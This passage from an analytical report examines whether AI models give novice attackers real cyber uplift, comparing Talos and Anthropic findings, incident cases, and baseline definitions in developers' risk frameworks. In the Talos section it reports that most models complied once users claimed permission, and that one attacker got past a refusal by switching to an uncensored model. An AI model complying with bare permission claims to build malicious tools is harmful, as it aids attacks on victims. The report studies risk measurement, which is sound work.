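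*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026), from Cisco's security research group, Talos, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Talos collected logs of attackers' conversations with AI tools from the attackers' own computers and found that what people achieved depended largely on the skill they already had. Novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked, but the programs had limited functions and the novices struggled to improve them. Advanced users got the models to build sophisticated tools.

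The two findings can both be true, because Anthropic mostly measured what people used the model for and how dangerous those uses were, while Talos looked at the quality of what they got. A beginner can ask for help with 16 techniques and get a poor program for each.

Anthropic's correlation between skill and danger may also be weaker than the one among attackers in general because of how the accounts were selected. A skilled attacker might attract attention even with modest requests, while an unskilled one might do so only by asking for something dangerous. The 832 accounts also excluded any without enough detail to classify.

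Talos's logs came from people who had left them where investigators could find them, so careful attackers are probably missing. But the logs are direct evidence that novices built working malicious tools with AI. They also give reason to doubt that safeguards will keep p₁ low. Most models complied after the user simply claimed to have permission, and one person whose model refused switched to an uncensored version that completed the task. By contrast, OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 completely on *ExploitGym*, so a safeguard may perform differently on a benchmark than it does against attackers.

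### Individual attacks

The newest cases are more dramatic, but reports on them give less information about the attackers. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruder accessed subscriber records and, within 13 minutes, planted remote-control programs on three servers. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites at a cost of $50.

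Miessler's *AI Hacking Incidents* includes a few cases that seem closer to novice uplift. In two from early 2025, teenagers in Japan reportedly used programs made with AI against the companies Kaikatsu Frontier and Rakuten Mobile. Another entry, from March 2025, describes a novice who built malware.

| Case | Was the attacker unskilled? | Did AI supply a missing skill? | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
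| Espionage against governments and infrastructure, reported in 2025 | No, a state-sponsored group | No sign of it; AI replaced labour | Guru and colleagues, from Anthropic's own data |
| Automatic attacks on French websites | Unknown; the builder was probably skilled | Unknown | Google, as Otto reports |
| Internet provider | Unknown | Unknown | Microsoft, as The Hacker News reports |
| More than 100 company websites | Unknown | Unknown | IBTimes UK, second-hand |
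| Teenagers in Japan | Possibly, but age is a poor guide to skill | Possibly | *AI Hacking Incidents*, evidence graded "suspected" |
| Novice malware builder | Yes, by the tracker's description | Probably | *AI Hacking Incidents*, evidence graded "confirmed" |

The tracker's grades apply only to whether the attacker used AI. "Confirmed" means that someone with direct evidence, such as the model's developer or the victim, has said the attacker used AI, not that anyone tested the attacker's skill. The last case in the table is the best match for novice uplift, but even it concerns building malware, which falls far short of completing an attack.

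Speed and price are also poor evidence of uplift for novices. A skilled attacker with prepared scripts might take over three servers in 13 minutes too, and the $50 figure leaves out the operator's prior knowledge and setup time.

### What the attacker would have done anyway

By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 289 attacks. AI carried out part of the attack in none of the 27 from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 from 2026. The increase is so large that attackers are almost certainly using agents more. But the tracker counts published reports, and AI attacks have become a popular subject. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 attacks. The list also includes many scams that used fake voices or videos, which have little to do with exploits.

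Each developer sees only part of an attacker's activity. When the person in Talos's logs switched to an uncensored model, the first model's developer would have seen a refusal and perhaps counted it as a success for its safeguards. When attackers run open-weight models on their own machines, developers may see nothing. Attribution is also uncertain. Google inferred from comments in the code that the operators of exploit_agent spoke Russian, but someone could have planted those comments to mislead investigators.

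A bigger difficulty is that none of these cases shows what would have happened without AI. Suppose N attacks succeed with AI, and the same people would have attempted the same attacks anyway. The number that AI added is

**N(1 − p₀/p₁)**

An investigator could write the same incident report whether AI accounted for few of the successful attacks or most of them. If 100 attacks succeed with AI, the model added 10 successes if the attackers would have been 90% as likely to succeed without it, but 90 if they would have been only 10% as likely.

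Counts of all attacks, with and without AI, avoid part of this problem, because extra attacks should raise the total. Attackers exploited vulnerabilities in 32% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 18% the year before. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI has cut the time attackers take to exploit known flaws from months to hours, though the data are from 2025 and predate the latest models. According to Otto, Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025.

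These increases are what we would expect if AI were making exploits easier to produce, but they could also partly reflect slower patching or better detection. None of the counts separates beginners from professionals, so the increases could come from professionals increasing their output as easily as from beginners succeeding for the first time.

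## How the comparison baseline is defined and estimated

Incident reports can't show what attackers would have achieved without AI, so anyone measuring uplift has to define "without AI" and then estimate how well people would do under that condition. Developers and researchers have defined it in several incompatible ways.

### Baselines in published use

The simplest baseline is a person with no AI model, the example used in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. This baseline doesn't specify what else the person may use. At one extreme, they have only what they already know, like the untrained workers who tried to crash programs without help in the HaCRS study. Several trials let the comparison group search the web. The baseline could also allow every tool that was public by a fixed date, and some developers now include earlier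 AI models.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a baseline "post-AI" if it includes the riskiest models already available, and "pre-AI" if it excludes modern AI. Its review of developers' safety policies found that the policies do not consistently specify which baseline they mean. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar choice between a standard fixed at one point in time and an assessment of the risk a new model adds.

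*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares assessments of AI risk against a baseline to a rule in European transport regulation that a new system must be no riskier than the existing state of the art. Most established safety-critical industries measure against a stable baseline, but AI developers do not share one.

### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks and when a model needs stronger safeguards, uses several baselines. To be tracked, a risk must be "net new", meaning that people without frontier AI could not bring about the outcome using "existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)". The framework's thresholds use other baselines.

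| Part of the framework | What OpenAI compares the model with | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Net new" test for tracking a risk | Existing tools and resources, without frontier AI | 2021, as an example |
| Biology and chemistry, High threshold | A novice with unlimited access to older tools | 2021 |
| Cybersecurity, High threshold | "Existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks | None |
| Cybersecurity, Critical threshold | Nothing; the model must reach a fixed level of ability | None |
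| AI self-improvement, High threshold | OpenAI's own researchers | 2024 |

This version of the framework dates from April 2025 and apparently still applies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would "evolve" the framework, but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the Critical threshold and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

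Because 2021 is five years after the Cyber Grand Challenge final, the baseline, read literally, includes fuzzers, Metasploit, published exploits, angr and Mechanical Phish's code. It is less clear whether the baseline includes Mayhem, which is closed-source.

A risk can still be net new if the outcome was impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An attack that only experts could carry out in 2021 would be net new if a model let a novice do it. The biology threshold is harder to interpret, because "unlimited access" to a tool does not necessarily include the skill to use it. If OpenAI applied the same wording to cyberattacks, someone would have to find out what novices could do with Mechanical Phish.

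In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi objects to requiring a specific threat to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new and either immediate or irreversible all at once. The objection has little effect on cybersecurity, which OpenAI already tracks. The baseline matters even less once a model reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI says Astra reached that threshold because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, a judgement that does not depend on what a novice could do with older tools.

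A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and EU law. Its lowest cybersecurity tier includes both help "equivalent to publicly available resources" and material technical help with attacks that use known methods. A model that adds nothing to a web search could therefore be in the same tier as one that helps a novice complete a well-known attack. The next tier requires substantial uplift to small organisations and doesn't mention novices.

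### Risk at the margin

Studies of misuse often show that a model can give someone dangerous information without accounting for what that person could already have found online. To judge the marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what the model adds, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. They found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they checked against this framework. Those six studies had not shown an increase in risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

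*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that anyone can download. A release adds little risk if it only reproduces abilities people can already get cheaply and easily, and a release well below the frontier needs only lighter checks. But a comparison made on release day can go out of date, because users can train the model further and weaken its safeguards. According to the framework, most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools or proprietary models.

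GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible approach in general. Its concern is with companies whose policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Each company can then point to another's model as the baseline. If r₀ is the risk before any of the models and rᵢ is the risk after release number i, the increases add up as follows:

**(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ − r₀**

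Suppose ten successive model releases each raise novices' success rate by 4 percentage points, taking it from 5% to 45%. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase over the previous model, although novices now succeed nine times as often as before the first release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* warns of this problem and recommends that developers make clear which baseline they use.

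*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share is naively a third to a tenth of the total risk. For a danger such as human extinction, dividing an unacceptable risk by ten would probably not make it acceptable. A developer can also make each increase in risk look smaller by releasing models in smaller steps.

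Defenders of the marginal-risk approach can reply that one company cannot undo another's release, and that holding back a model that adds nothing would protect nobody. That is a good argument about a single decision, but it is not a reason to stop tracking total risk. The critics' argument also doesn't count against including the 2016 exploit generators in the baseline, because those tools do not improve with each new model.

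### A baseline built from expert estimates

Murray and colleagues needed numbers for a world without AI because their risk models estimate expected harm with and without it. They built nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure in between. The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the results are not representative of cyberattacks in general.

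They divided each attack into steps, using the 14 tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the probabilities multiply:

**P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)**

Here sᵢ is success at step i, and B is either the AI model's benchmark result or the baseline without AI. Multiplying the step probabilities also compounds errors in them. Overestimating each of five probabilities by 10% makes the overall probability 61% too high, since 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61.

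The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programs. Experts looked at tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assumed attackers had a model that could solve it, then estimated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success at each step and damage. The scenario about ransomware attacks on small companies had ten such factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert gave 50 best guesses, with a range and reasons for each. They revised their estimates after a group discussion.

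The researchers approached 43 experts. Nine took part, and they estimated only the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

#### What the baseline contains

Murray and colleagues' baseline is a world in which attackers have no AI, or have AI too weak to solve even the easiest task the experts considered. They estimated it from past incidents, case studies and reports by police and security companies, mostly from the preceding two or three years. They assumed that AI had made little difference by then, noting that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. But that was five of the 40 tasks, so AI may have helped with some of the attacks in the data, which would make their estimates of uplift too low.

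This baseline includes older tools only to the extent that attackers used them. Historical success rates already reflect any use of exploit kits by criminals, while Mechanical Phish adds nothing if no criminals used it. This is sensible for estimating real harm, because it avoids crediting attackers with tools they ignored. But it doesn't measure what a novice might have achieved with a tool they never tried.

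None of the nine scenarios has a novice writing an exploit. The amateurs only send deceptive messages, while the attackers who exploit a flaw in internet-facing software are two levels higher on a five-level capability scale. The method also has trouble with new kinds of attack, because it defines efficacy and volume uplift as ratios, which are undefined when the baseline is zero. If unskilled attackers have never targeted the control systems of a uranium plant, for example, the baseline number of attacks is zero, and Murray and colleagues would have to guess the new number of attackers from scratch.

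The underlying data are poor too. Attackers rarely publish their failures, victims can report only the attacks they detect, and figures on how often a particular step succeeds are rare. Murray and colleagues found widely different values for the same statistic in different sources.

#### How uncertain the estimates are

With the AI models of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the average even when they expected little change. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase, but across the scenarios AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

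The small-company ransomware scenario is the only one with both human and simulated estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these factors, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold.

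One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower for the same factor. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told that it could also solve all the easier ones.

The state-of-the-art estimates assume a model that solves 55% of Cybench. Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from a model that solves every task. This case is now more relevant to the factors tied to Cybench, since Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved every task that Anthropic ran, but the human experts were least certain about it. The estimates also assume that attackers have full access to the model and that defenders do not adapt.

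### Do older exploit generators set the baseline?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that fuzzers and Metasploit left little for open models to add, and their argument can be extended to exploits. Laboratory systems were writing exploits automatically by 2011, Mayhem's exploits cost about $21 each in computer time, and the builders of Mechanical Phish released their code for free. If automatic exploit generation was already cheap and public, a model that writes an exploit in 2026 would seem to add nothing new.

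One objection is that the tools worked on a narrow range of flaws, mostly stack overflows. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. An attacker with no particular target could look for software with a flaw the tools can exploit. This is a good reply, although finding a worthwhile target also takes skill, and few of the Debian programs Mayhem exploited were worthwhile targets.

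The older tools were also tested on simplified targets. Even on programs designed for automatic analysis, the seven systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge together succeeded on only 20 of 82. Researchers simplify targets for language models too. *ExploitGym*'s main test, for instance, ran with the standard defences off. Crediting a model for beating an unprotected program but dismissing a solver that did the same would be inconsistent. A fair comparison would run both on the same targets, without assuming that they would do equally well.

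The need for expert operators is a more serious problem. Let *b* be the probability that a novice can get an older tool working, and *t* the tool's success rate on the chosen targets. By the same reasoning as for agents, the tool raises the novice's baseline, p₀, by

**b(t − p₀)**

The best single system in the Cyber Grand Challenge succeeded on 15 of the 82 programs, so t was about 18%. Suppose a novice with only a search engine would succeed on 2% of the programs, and one novice in ten could run the system. The system would then raise the baseline by 1.6 percentage points. Even if every novice could run it, the increase would be only 16 points.

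There is little sign that anyone had packaged solvers for unskilled attackers by 2021. Supporters can argue that experts often package their work for other people, as Metasploit did for individual exploits, and that a well-designed interface might have done the same for solvers, bringing b close to 1. If a novice now gets Mechanical Phish running because a language model explains the error messages, the improvement is uplift from the language model.

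The strongest objection to this baseline is that nobody has measured how novices perform with exploit generators. But leaving them out of a trial's control group is also an assumption, because it in effect sets b to zero without testing it. The evidence does favour a low value. Even the team that built Mechanical Phish struggled to run it, and Heelan doubted that the 2011 system would save a beginner any training.

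Kapoor and colleagues' paper also gives a reason not to infer a novice's baseline from the existence of a tool. They applied their framework to altered sexual images of real people made without their consent. Although Photoshop had long made such images possible, they judged that open models added considerable risk, partly because the models made the task much easier for non-experts. By the same standard, a model that lets a beginner write an exploit could add a lot of risk even though experts had automated the task years earlier. The older results on automatic exploit generation are much more relevant to the baseline for a state or a well-funded criminal group, which could have hired people to run such a system.

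### One result against five baselines

Suppose that 45% of novices with a new AI model can exploit a flaw in a small Linux program within a day. All the figures in this example are invented.

| What the comparison group has | Success without the new model | Uplift from the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only what they already know | 1% | 44 points |
| Web search, no AI | 10% | 35 points |
| Anything public in 2021, if they can find it | 11% | 34 points |
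| The same, plus an installed exploit generator and a short guide | 22% | 23 points |
| Web search and last year's AI model | 40% | 5 points |

The novices with the new model did equally well in every row. But if a developer's policy required stronger safeguards at 30 points of uplift, the model would need them under the first three comparisons but not the last two.

The third and fourth rows contain the same software, but in the third a novice has to find the exploit generator, install it and learn what it does. A trial could approximate the third row by giving people web access and forbidding AI, although the web has changed since 2021. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and many of the exploits online are AI-generated junk. The fourth row requires a group that receives the generator in working order, and no published trial appears to have included one.

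Such a group would need about 175 people, and so would the group it is compared with, to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 11% and 22%. Each group would be larger than RAND's entire trial. Researchers could first measure b with fewer people by asking novices to install the tool and run it on a practice program. If only 3 of 60 succeeded, b would probably be below about 14%. Even a tool that worked on half of the targets would then raise the baseline by less than 7 percentage points.
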